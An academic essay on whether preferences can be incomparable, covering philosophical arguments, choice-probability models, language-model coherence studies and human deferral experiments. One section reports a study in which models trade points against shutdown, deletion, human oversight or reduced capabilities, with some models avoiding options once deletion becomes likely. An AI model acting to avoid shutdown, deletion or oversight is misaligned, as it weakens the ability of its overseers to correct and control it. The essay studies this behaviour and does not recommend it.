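Ignorance also affects judgments and choices differently. Suppose a chooser's estimate of the difference in value between A and B follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the value of 10 hectares. Adding one hectare to the wetland raises the probability that it is the better project from 50 to only 54 percent, so an honest chooser would hesitate to say that A+ is better than B. But the expected value of A+ is higher than that of B by the value of one hectare, so a chooser that maximises expected value would pick A+ every time. Ignorance of this kind explains why a chooser might not call A+ better, but it could explain a failure to choose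 A+ only if the chooser has no settled probabilities or doesn't act on expected value.

### Vagueness in "better"

John Broome attributes apparent incomparability to vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he keeps one option fixed and lines up versions of the other from worst to best. Suppose the fixed option is the ten paintings and the line consists of wetlands from 1 to 100 hectares. The smallest wetlands are worse than the paintings, the largest are better, and those between 5 and 20 hectares seem neither better nor worse. If only one size fell into this middle zone, Broome would call that wetland equal to the paintings. A wider zone can take two forms. Under "hard indeterminacy", the claims that the wetland is better and that the paintings are better are both false. Under "soft indeterminacy", both claims are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither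 true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome argues that the zone must be soft. His main premise is the collapsing principle: for any x and y, if it is false that y is better than x and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Suppose that the zone is hard but has a blurred upper edge. For a wetland on that edge, it is false that the paintings are better, and neither true nor false that the wetland is better. The collapsing principle then implies that it is true that the wetland is better, which is a contradiction. A hard zone would therefore need sharp edges, and "better than" seems too vague for that.

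Critics have focused on Broome's principle. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls it dubious, and the encyclopedia reports several counterexamples. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, gives a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability. But the objection from vagueness doesn't need the principle. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, claims more modestly that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Others consider vagueness the simpler explanation, since everyone already accepts that evaluative words can be vague.

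Chang answers by asking what would happen if people had to give an answer. If Jack and Jill each had to call a borderline case of baldness "bald" or "not bald", either could toss a coin, and if their answers differed they would have nothing left to argue about. But if they had to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, different answers would be a real disagreement. An opponent could reply that they are only weighting the aspects of creativity differently, much as people can draw the line for "bald" in different places. Chang responds that they can argue about the choice of weights too. She allows that there might be another kind of vagueness whose borderline cases remain open to argument, but says that its defenders would have to explain it.

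This is a reasonable case against ordinary vagueness, but it relies on how people argue about hard cases. The choices could be the same in a hard zone and a soft one, because in either case the chooser would show no preference between 5 and 20 hectares.

### Options on a par

Chang accepts that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but denies that this makes them incomparable. That would follow only if there were no other way for options to compare, and she proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par".

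Chang's example assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small change could make two comparable artists incomparable. If it can't, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

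Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the small-improvement argument may be a sorites, an argument that reaches a false conclusion through steps that each seem plausible. In the standard example, removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is still a heap.

Chang restricts the argument to cases where a gain in one respect can be balanced against a loss in another. Suppose one state gives two people well-being of 10 and 9, and another gives them 9 and 10. The two states are incomparable under a rule that calls one state better than another only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But raising the first person's well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better than the first, so a small change can turn incomparability into comparability. The idealised person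 in Benavoli and colleagues' proof, who has one scale for nature and another for art, follows a rule of this kind, so Chang's argument gives no reason to say that this person's options are on a par.

Parity matters for theories of rational choice because Chang holds that a justified choice requires comparable options. It matters less for measuring preferences, because Hamadi and Kaci's broad definition of incomparability already includes options on a par.

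### Reasons that may not combine

In *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010), Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza claim that the argument's two main premises conflict, even if each looks plausible alone, and question whether anyone should accept the premises together. In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), Carlson replies that changing one of the premises avoids the conflict.

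This exchange concerns whether rationality requires complete preferences. An experimenter can observe the premises instead of arguing for them, but has to make sure that they are true of the chooser at the same time. Suppose that a model draws one of two rankings at random whenever it answers. Half the time it puts nature first and ranks A+ above A above B. The other half it puts art first and ranks B above A+ above A. Then

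p(A,B) = 0.5, p(A+,A) = 1 and p(A+,B) = 0.5.

These results fit the pattern used in the small-improvement argument, yet the model has a complete and transitive ranking every time it answers. It never ranks A and B as equal, so the evidence against a tie is still correct. But it does prefer one of them each time, so it would be a mistake to infer step 1 from the even split.

### What the choices can establish

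In *Take the Sugar* (2010), Hare considers a chooser who has no preference between two options and still has none after someone adds a small bonus, or "sweetener", to one of them. He asks what this chooser should do when it can't see which option has the sweetener. In the fund's case, a coin toss could decide which of two sealed envelopes contains the wetland project and which contains the paintings. Someone then attaches $100 to the envelope on the right.

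The fund has a good reason to take the envelope on the right. Each envelope gives it an even chance of either project, and the one on the right adds $100. But the fund also knows that it would have no preference if it looked inside. It would then be choosing either between the wetland and the paintings plus $100, or between the paintings and the wetland plus $100, and the extra $100 would not settle either choice. Hare favours taking the envelope with the extra $100.

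The case suggests a check for experiments, which is to offer the $100 both when the chooser can see the projects and when they are hidden. A chooser that ignores the money when the projects are visible but takes it when they are hidden has detected the money and prefers having it, so the improvement is less likely to have been too small to matter. Ignoring the money in both situations doesn't show that the improvement was too small, because a chooser with incomplete preferences might reasonably refuse to be guided by it in either.

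Even if the chooser prefers A+ to B, A and B may not have been equal. Suppose again that the chooser has no preference between the paintings and any wetland from 5 to 20 hectares. Adding one hectare makes no difference to the choice if the wetland has 10 hectares, but makes the chooser prefer the wetland if it has 20, even though the 20-hectare wetland and the paintings were not equal. Testing in both directions helps show how wide this range is. If the chooser prefers the wetland when one hectare is added and the paintings when one is removed, the range with no preference is less than two hectares wide. That is close to a tie for most practical purposes, though it doesn't prove an exact one.

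If a chooser with transitive preferences reliably prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A+ and B, that is good evidence that A and B are not exactly tied. It doesn't show why the chooser lacks a preference. More facts about the projects might remove ignorance, and a second improvement can rule out a fixed threshold. But strict incomparability, parity and vagueness can all produce the same choices among A, A+ and B, so repeating those choices wouldn't distinguish them.

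## Does a small improvement change a language model's choice?

For a language model, the small-improvement test has to compare choice probabilities instead of single choices. Suppose a model splits evenly between the 10-hectare wetland A and the ten paintings B, and nearly always picks the 11-hectare wetland A+ over A:

p(A,B) = 0.50 and p(A+,A) = 0.98.

The researcher then has the model choose between A+ and B many times.

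### What a tie predicts

In the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between A and B means they have the same value. The gap in value between A+ and A is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89, so the gap between A+ and B must be the same, and Bradley–Terry predicts p(A+,B) = 0.98. If the language model instead has no ranking of wetlands against paintings and picks at random, the extra hectare should make almost no difference, and p(A+,B) should stay near 0.50.

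A small sample can distinguish these predictions. In twenty choices, A+ would win 19 or 20 times on average if A and B were tied and 10 times if the model picked at random. The test also works with a poor estimate of the starting split. If A wins 10 of 20 choices against B, its true probability of winning could plausibly be between 0.30 and 0.70, but even at 0.30 the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A+ will beat B 95 percent of the time.

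The choice between A+ and A checks whether the model is answering at random. A model that answered at random would split evenly on that pair too, so a value of 0.98 shows that the tested model can respond reliably to one extra hectare.

Researchers should report results for each option order separately, because pooling them can make position bias look like random picking. A model might compare two wetlands correctly in either order but name the first option whenever it compares a wetland with a set of paintings. Its pooled probability of choosing the wetland over the paintings (B) would then be 0.50 for both A and A+, just as with random picking. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models express indifference by repeating the same letter. The small-improvement test can check this. If a model still repeats the letter after A is improved to A+, it cannot be expressing an exact tie both times,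 because B cannot be exactly as good as both A and A+ when A+ is better than A.

The test works only for pairs where the model initially chooses each option about half the time. If a model has no ranking between wetlands and paintings but always chooses the wetland, p(A,B) is already 1, and improving the wetland can't raise it.

### Simple scalability

Bradley–Terry is one example of a broader assumption that psychologists call simple scalability. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, credits the term to a 1964 work by Krantz and explains that each option has a position on one scale of value, with choice probabilities depending only on the two positions. In symbols,

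p(A,B) = F(u(A), u(B)),

where F rises with the value of the first option and falls with the value of the second. Tversky and Russo studied what this assumption implies for choices in 1969.

When two options have the same value, F must equal one half, and any difference in value moves it away from one half. An even split therefore implies u(A) = u(B), and either option can replace the other in any comparison:

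p(A+,B) = F(u(A+), u(B)) = F(u(A+), u(A)) = p(A+,A).

This derivation doesn't depend on the shape of F. If p(A+,B) is clearly below p(A+,A), that is evidence against every model that satisfies simple scalability, including Bradley–Terry and any Thurstone model in which options vary independently with equal variance.

People regularly violate the assumption. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the probabilistic version of the small-improvement test to Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1958 considered a consumer evenly split between two bundles of goods because the trade-offs were hard to evaluate. According to He and Natenzon, it would be unreasonable to expect a small addition to one bundle to remove all the difficulty. In a version that others attribute to Savage, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child still hesitates between the pony and a second bicycle that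 has a bell, but immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without.

Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in judgments of size. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. When two rectangles had equal area but different shapes, the inmates picked each half the time. They picked a slightly larger rectangle over the one with a similar shape 85 percent of the time, but over the one with a different shape only 67 percent of the time. Simple scalability requires those two percentages to be equal.

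He and Natenzon report a similar result for money. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. When a third lottery was obviously better than the low-risk one, students chose it over the low-risk lottery 95 percent of the time but over the high-risk lottery only 78 percent of the time. When the third lottery was obviously worse than the low-risk one, they chose it over the low-risk lottery 4 percent of the time and over the high-risk lottery 33 percent of the time.

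The rectangles also show that a violation of simple scalability alone doesn't establish incomparability. Two of them had exactly the same area, so they were truly tied. The inmates found it harder to compare areas across different shapes, and this lowered how often they chose the larger rectangle from 85 percent to 67. A language model with p(A+,B) = 0.67 may likewise have a scale of value that it applies less accurately to options of different kinds.

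### Why researchers should improve both options

The rectangle and lottery results both come from changing only one of two evenly matched options. A Thurstone model can explain results like these even if the original options were tied, because it gives each option its own variance as well as its own mean.

Suppose A and B have the same mean value, and the values of A and A+ each have a standard deviation of 1. For the language model to pick A+ over A 98 percent of the time, A+ must have a mean about 2.9 higher than A's. If the language model picks A+ over B only 55 percent of the time, the Thurstone model can fit this by giving B a standard deviation of about 23. B's value then varies so much from one occasion to the next that an advantage of 2.9 rarely matters.

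This explanation predicts how often B+, the set of 11 paintings, will beat A. If B+ also beats B 98 percent of the time, its mean must be far enough above B's to outweigh the variation in both sets. With a standard deviation of 23 for each, the gap would be about 67. A has the same mean as B but varies much less, so B+ should beat A more than 99 percent of the time.

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With equal means for A and B and independent variation,

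- p(A+,B) can be lower than p(A+,A) only if B varies more than A, and
- p(B+,A) can be lower than p(B+,B) only if A varies more than B.

If the choice between a wetland and a set of paintings stays close to even when either option is improved, a Thurstone model with independent variation cannot fit the results, whatever its variances.

| Explanation | p(A,B) | p(A+,A) | p(A+,B) | p(B+,B) | p(B+,A) |
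|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers to every question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tie, Bradley–Terry model | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tie, with a very large variance for the paintings | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Tie, with variation that options of the same kind share | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| No ranking across kinds, with random picking | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

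The fourth row of numbers shows that a single scale can be consistent with the results of even this stronger test. If the values of all wetlands rise and fall together, and so do the values of all sets of paintings, A+ will almost always stay ahead of A while the order of wetlands and paintings keeps changing. The figures in that row result from equal variances, a correlation of about 0.996 within each kind, and no correlation between kinds.

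He and Natenzon describe a general model that includes this case:

p(A,B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B) ).

The distance d(A,B) measures how different two options are. A large distance makes them harder to compare and moves the choice probability towards 0.50. Even when A and B are exactly tied, p(A+,B) can be arbitrarily close to 0.50, but it must stay above 0.50 because A+ has a higher value than B.

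Distinguishing a 55 percent choice rate from a 50 percent one with reasonable confidence would take nearly 800 independent answers, so making the improvement larger is more practical. If errors follow a bell curve and the distance between wetlands and paintings stays the same, a wetland that wins 55 percent of choices after one improvement should win about 65 percent after three equal improvements and 90 percent after ten. If a chooser cannot rank a wide range of wetlands against the paintings, its choices would stay near 50 percent until the wetland left that range.

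Neither approach rules out a mixture of orderings. Si's example is a snack experiment in which KitKat beat M&M's in 84 percent of choices, M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58 percent, and KitKat beat fruit snacks in only 61 percent. A population of people who each have a fixed ranking can produce these figures, but a single scale can't, because KitKat would then beat fruit snacks at least as often as it beats M&M's. In Si's reconstruction, 39 percent put fruit snacks first, and most of the others rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.

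A mixture does restrict what can happen. Any ranking that puts A+ above A and A above B also puts A+ above B, so in a mixture

p(A+,B) ≥ p(A+,A) + p(A,B) − 1.

With the figures 0.98 and 0.50, the lower limit is 0.48, so a mixture could produce a result of 0.50. This is always possible because the test starts from an even split. Researchers can at least avoid creating a mixture themselves by running the test separately for each wording of the question before pooling the answers.

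### One hundred value ladders

The largest experiment of this kind on language models is a study of coherence, *Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026). They start from the idea that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into "value ladders" of seven statements each. The original is step 4. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote worse versions for steps 1 to 3 and better versions for steps 5 to 7.

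The researchers' presentation of the study, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, includes a ladder of increasing happiness. At step 1 a person feels a faint flicker of contentment, at step 4 they are happy, and at step 7 their happiness is more intense than anything they have felt before. Each step lasts ten minutes because the researchers wanted to vary the quality of an outcome and not its quantity. They left out sums of money for the same reason, as well as events that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the Electoral College.

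They began with 146 ladders, revised 35 of them by hand, and used another model, GPT-5.5, to check them all. A ladder survived if GPT-5.5

- preferred the higher step in at least 95 percent of pairwise questions,
- put all seven statements in exactly the intended order, and
- did not find strong evidence that most of the steps changed something besides the intended property.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The last check was lenient, because the researchers kept the 115 of 146 ladders with inconclusive results as well as the 9 that passed outright. Some steps may therefore change more than one thing, which would weaken the comparison for the same reason that a shift in the basis of comparison weakens the philosophical argument.

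Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other parts of the list. They asked each question ten times in each order, at a temperature of zero. For each ladder and fixed statement, this gives a curve of seven choice probabilities, or 3,000 curves for each model. They call a curve monotone if the probability of choosing the ladder statement never falls as the ladder rises:

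p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The experiment covered 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average, and the least accurate configuration did so 90.8 percent of the time. But only 59.5 percent of the curves against fixed statements were monotone. That share ranged from 10.1 percent for the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had only the initial stage of training on text, to 80.1 percent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

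| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly increased the share of monotone curves for the three GPT-5.4 models and made little difference for Nemotron and Opus. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid, it reduced the share by almost 9 points.

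Size did not predict coherence either. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. For the 3-billion-parameter Ministral, 58.2 percent of curves were monotone, about the same share as for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues see this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherent values emerge with scale. They add that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

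The results also varied by subject. With reasoning off, an average of 68 percent of curves were monotone for ladders about life and species, 40 percent for religion and 38 percent for personal freedom. With reasoning on, the figures were 89, 43 and 39 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreement about religion and freedom in their training data. This is possible, but quirks in the wording of a few statements could explain the differences just as well, because the life and species figures come from four ladders, the personal freedom figures from three and the religion figures from one.

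### How serious the failures are

A curve fails the monotonicity test if it falls at all, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 counts the same as a drop from 0.95 to 0.05. Only the larger drop means that the model mostly chose A over B and then mostly chose B over A+. MINT Lab describes the failures as cycles of this kind and gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. The probability of choosing happiness fell twice, between steps 3 and 4 and between steps 6 and 7. A fall creates a cycle only if it crosses one half, so the share of curves that aren't monotone overstates the share that contain cycles.

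Other measures in the study confirm that the models respond to the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest monotone curve to each set of seven probabilities and found that it explained 93 percent of the variation on average. The upward trend was statistically significant in 77.2 percent of curves. Only 10.1 percent of the GLM-4.5 base model's curves were monotone, but 87.4 percent had a significant upward trend, so most of them seem to rise with dips along the way.

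All of these figures are harder to interpret at temperature zero, where even the slightest lean looks unanimous. If rewording the ladder statement moves a lean from 51–49 to 49–51, the recorded probability drops from 1 to 0. The ten repetitions of a question in each order are also nearly identical, at least when the model answers without reasoning, so twenty answers may contain little more information than two.

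### What the ladders reveal about incomparability

Ajayi and colleagues draw no conclusions about incomparability, so the inferences that follow are not theirs. A chooser with incomparable pairs can still satisfy their principle, which requires only transitivity. Incomparability leads to a falling curve only when the chooser does not rank several steps against the fixed statement and makes those choices inconsistently.

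The monotonicity score therefore depends heavily on how a model chooses between options it cannot rank. Suppose a model cannot rank any of the seven happiness statements against saving the alligator, and names the first option every time. All seven probabilities are exactly 0.50, so the curve never falls and the model scores 100 percent. Now suppose a second model also cannot rank them, but picks independently at random with an underlying probability of one half. Its seven results will vary by chance, and the probability that they never fall is about 0.2 percent, so its score would be nearly zero.

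A high score can also mean that a model hardly responds to the ladder. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the largest share of monotone curves, 80.1 percent, but the smallest share with a significant upward trend, 58.0 percent, so at least 22 percent of its curves were monotone without a detectable rise. Many of these could be flat at 0 or 1 because one outcome is far better than the other, and then a small improvement shouldn't change the choice. But any that are flat at 0.50 show the pattern that incomparability predicts, and the study counts them as coherent.

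Ajayi and colleagues report that win probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1. This does not fit a model that chooses at random between options that are incomparable or exactly tied. Some options could still be incomparable, since a model can consistently pick the same option from a pair it does not rank. But the small-improvement test requires pairs that start with an even split, so most of the data cannot be used for it.

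A re-analysis could keep only the curves in which the original statement, step 4, wins about half the time against the fixed statement. The researchers would then check that the model reliably prefers step 5 to step 4 and step 4 to step 3. If the original statement ties with the fixed one, simple scalability predicts that step 5 will beat the fixed statement almost every time and step 3 will lose to it almost every time. If the model has no ranking between these statements and the fixed one and picks at random, both steps should win about half the time.

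At a temperature of zero, the order of the options would decide the answer for most of the selected pairs. It would be better to ask about those pairs again at a temperature of 1.0, or to read the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, keeping the two orders separate in either case. The researchers would also have to build ladders for the fixed statements, because only one side of each pair improves in the existing study and a large variance for the other side could explain a weak response.

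### Graded penalties in a points game

Researchers can also test a series of small changes by attaching a penalty or reward to an option and gradually increasing it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, did this in a game where a language model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 also brings free time. The researchers varied the size of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran each level 50 times.

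A model that weighs points against shutdown on a single scale should pick 3 points with the penalty when the penalty is small, and switch to 2 points without it once the penalty is large enough. Near the switch, the two options are nearly tied, so one more penalty level should decide the choice. If the model does not rank points against shutdown over a wide range of penalties, its answers could stay mixed or arbitrary over several levels.

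In 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model picked 3. Mikaelson and colleagues judged only 5 combinations to be coherent, and classified 17 as weak trade-offs and 26 as showing no trade-off. In one of the five coherent combinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its choices gradually as capability restrictions became more severe. The other four had a sharp switch: GPT-4o with reduced computing power, and Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with deletion.

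Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of a small change settling a choice. It picked 3 when the chance of deletion was 40 percent or less and avoided 3 when the chance was 50 percent or more. Any range in which the model doesn't rank points against deletion must therefore be narrow. But a simple rule, such as avoiding deletion when it is at least as likely as not, would produce the same switch, so the result doesn't establish that the model has an exchange rate between points and deletion.

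The count of five depends on how coherence is defined. As in the ladder study, a single dip could disqualify a combination. GPT-4o's share of points-maximising choices changed by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, and the effect size was larger than in any of the four combinations with a sharp switch. Mikaelson and colleagues still called the result weak because the change was irregular. With 50 runs at each level, chance alone can produce small dips in a curve that rises or falls gradually. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

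The 26 combinations without a trade-off are not good evidence of incomparability either. In 14 of them, the model's choices did not change between levels. The instructions told the models to maximise points, and 3 always gives the most points, so a model that simply follows the instructions would choose 3 every time without weighing anything else. Mikaelson and colleagues report that the Claude models strongly resisted moving away from 3, which fits this explanation.

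Models can also misread the wording of the levels. Mikaelson and colleagues chose concrete penalties partly because of an earlier experiment by Keeling and colleagues (2024), which described pain in words and numbers. Some models in that experiment treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". The value ladders mark their steps with similar phrases, so a reversal there could occur because the model misread an adverb. Asking the model to compare neighbouring steps directly, as Ajayi and colleagues did, helps to catch such mistakes, but the points game doesn't include a direct comparison between two levels of the same penalty.

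## What have experiments on people learned from letting them decline to choose?

Economists have run experiments in which people may decline to choose, partly because forced choices give only indirect evidence that someone has no ranking. If a person can report that she has no ranking of the wetland A and the paintings B, researchers don't have to infer it from an even split of choices.

The main difficulty is that an indifferent person may decline too. If she ranks A and B as exactly equal, she loses nothing by skipping the question, and skipping saves effort. Economists have tried to solve this by adding a separate answer for ties, charging a small fee for putting off the choice, and designing payments that reward truthful answers.

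### A separate answer for ties

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". Each subject compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They also made the same 50 comparisons under forced choice, with the two rounds in random order.

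Paying participants for questions they leave open is hard, because somebody still has to pick a gamble. In experiments that Cohen, Jaffray and Said ran in the 1980s, the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". If a coin flip decides instead, people who enjoy leaving things to chance have a reason to say they don't know.

Nielsen and Rigotti based subjects' payment on a choice between two gambles that the subjects were never asked to compare. They told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their other answers and make this choice for them. The algorithm would use any preference or tie they reported, but ignore comparisons they answered with "I don't know". Subjects therefore had a reason to report a ranking when they knew it, and to avoid guesses that might mislead the algorithm.

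A draft from May 2022 and a later version with additional subjects both report that 39 percent of people (252 of 639 in the later version) said "I don't know" at least once. They gave this answer in only 2.1 percent of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3 percent with the other.

Subjects used the two neutral answers differently. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93 percent reported a tie and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. They tended to report ties when two gambles had similar payoffs, and unknown rankings when the payoffs differed more. With each gamble plotted as a point on a graph of its two payoffs, the average distance from the $14-or-$2 gamble was 5.96 for ties and 9.20 for unknown rankings. One would expect this if people find it hard to weigh large gains in one outcome against large losses in the other.

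Subjects reported ties in 4.5 percent of comparisons, more often than they said they didn't know. This is surprising, because a tiny change in either payoff should break an exact tie. Some of these answers may have meant only that the gambles were too close in value to tell apart. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, used judgments of line length to study indifference that covers a range of small differences and varies at random.

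It is less clear that "I don't know" meant incomparability. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new subjects gambles with hidden payoffs or needless arithmetic. When both gambles paid $14 in one case and different unknown amounts in the other, 36 percent said they didn't know how to rank them. About half said so when the payoffs were expressions such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1). People were evidently willing to give this answer when they were stuck, but here they were stuck because of missing information or difficult sums rather than a conflict between values.

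In the main experiment, subjects may also have been unsure how likely the word was to be a verb. But 36 percent of those who were certain of their estimate reported an unknown ranking, compared with 43 percent of those who were uncertain. When the researchers gave new subjects the exact odds, the share was 37 percent. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from unsettled tastes, in this case for risk. The results seem to support them in that uncertainty about the odds is not the main cause, but a person who knows the odds may still not have worked out which gamble she prefers.

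The experiment also produced data relevant to a small-improvement test. Suppose a subject doesn't know how to rank a gamble against the reference, and a second gamble pays more than the first in both cases. When subjects had a strict preference between the second gamble and the reference, they favoured the gamble 87 percent of the time. The figure was 89 percent when they had ranked the first gamble as tied with the reference, so this check doesn't distinguish ties from incomparability. How often subjects still couldn't rank the second gamble would be more informative, but these percentages count only strict preferences.

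### What changes under forced choice

When subjects stated a strict preference with all four answers available, they chose the other gamble under forced choice 14 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal incomplete preferences that people don't know they have. On this interpretation, nearly all subjects had some incomplete preferences. The May 2022 draft reports that 94 percent reversed at least one preference, and the later version that 98 percent either reversed a preference or said they didn't know.

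The 98 percent figure is weak evidence because each subject stated about 45 strict preferences. If inattention gave each preference an independent 5 percent chance of reversing, about 90 percent of subjects would reverse at least one. At the observed reversal rate of 14 percent, almost all of them would. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random variation in choice could produce the reversals.

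A better reason to connect reversals with incomparability is that people reversed their preferences more often in the comparisons where more people said they didn't know. The two shares were strongly correlated across the 24 comparisons with each reference gamble (0.83 for one reference gamble and 0.80 for the other). Some pairs are evidently harder to compare than others. But people also make mistakes on hard pairs when there is a correct answer, as the prison inmates did when they compared rectangles, so the correlation doesn't show that people lack a ranking.

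Forced choice also led to more violations of transitivity. Violations made up 4.0 percent of forced choices, compared with 1.7 percent of strict preferences when subjects could decline. The 1.7 percent figure rises to 3.3 percent if it includes violations that involve a reported tie.

Nielsen and Rigotti attribute a significant part of the transitivity violations under forced choice to ties and incomparability, but most of the violations need another explanation. Only 29 percent of them involved a pair that the subject had called a tie or had been unable to rank, and so did 22 percent of the transitive cases. The violation rate works out to about 5.2 percent in cases with such a pair and 3.7 percent in cases without one.

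### Paying to postpone a choice

Someone who ranks A and B as equal loses nothing by choosing either one immediately, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. Charging a small price to defer should therefore discourage people from deferring because of a tie, while someone who cannot rank the options may still be willing to pay.

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) describes an early experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), who let people defer choices between gambles and sure payments. Someone with a complete ranking should value exactly one sure sum as much as a given gamble. Danan and Ziegelmeyer instead allowed for a range of such sums. If a person pays to postpone the choice at several different sums, those sums can't all be tied with the gamble, because she prefers more money to less.

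In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues asked subjects to choose between headsets instead of gambles. Some subjects had to choose, while others could pay a small cost to defer until the end of the experiment. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 percent deferred, and choices were more consistent when subjects could defer. Most people who deferred departed from standard utility maximisation more by hesitating than by making contradictory choices.

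The difference in consistency seemed to shrink during the experiment, and there was some evidence that subjects who were forced to choose were learning their preferences by thinking about them. This suggests that some of the gaps in preferences were temporary, and that a person may defer because she hasn't yet formed a ranking she would reach with more thought.

Halevy and colleagues object that deferral has too many possible explanations. People may defer because their preferences are unstable, they like to keep their options open, or they expect to learn more. Charging people to defer can also hide incomparability. Someone who has no ranking between A and B but considers the decision unimportant may choose one just to avoid the fee.

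### Choosing several options at once

Gerasimou combined paid deferral with letting subjects report ties by selecting more than one option. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, describes the experiment in detail. The 282 subjects chose from 50 menus of two, three or four options, and each option was a pair of £10 gift cards. Half of the subjects had to select at least one option from each menu, while the other half could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

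At the end, each subject returned to one randomly drawn menu and received a reward from it:

- A subject who had selected some of the options, but not all, could take one of them and keep the full cash payment. Taking a different option reduced the payment.
- A subject who had selected everything received a random option and the full payment.
- A subject who had deferred now had to choose, and received slightly less cash.

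A person who ranks all the options as equal loses nothing by selecting everything, but someone who prefers one of them would risk receiving something worse. The payments therefore encourage people to select all their favourites and nothing else.

Selecting both A and B still doesn't prove a tie, because a person who can't rank them may also select both. Gerasimou therefore looked at choices across many menus and compared three models of how people choose. They make different predictions about the wetland and the paintings if the fund prefers A+ to A and, in the last two rows, can't rank either wetland against B:

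| Ranking and rule | Menu of A and B | Menu of A, A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking with A and B tied; select the best options | A and B | A+ |
| Incomplete ranking; select every option that no other option beats | A and B | A+ and B |
| Incomplete ranking; select an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defer | Defer | Defer |

The second row shows the pattern that Eliaz and Ok's test looks for. In the third row, deferral itself separates incomparability from a tie.

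In a 2026 description of the data, Gerasimou reports that utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33 percent of subjects, and that models with incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 percent. The earlier version gives 35 and 21 percent. In that version, nearly two thirds of the incomplete-preference group, or about one in seven of all subjects, had recovered preferences that showed the predicted distinction between indifference and indecisiveness.

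About 45 percent of subjects did not fit any of the three models well, so the 22 percent is not an estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences. The classification also depends on how many errors a researcher allows. Gerasimou (2022), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, analysed only the subjects who had to choose and tested only complete rankings. Utility maximisation fitted 100 of these 138 subjects if each was allowed up to 15 mistakes in 50 decisions. That allowance is generous, although none of 10,000 simulated random choosers made fewer than 25 mistakes.

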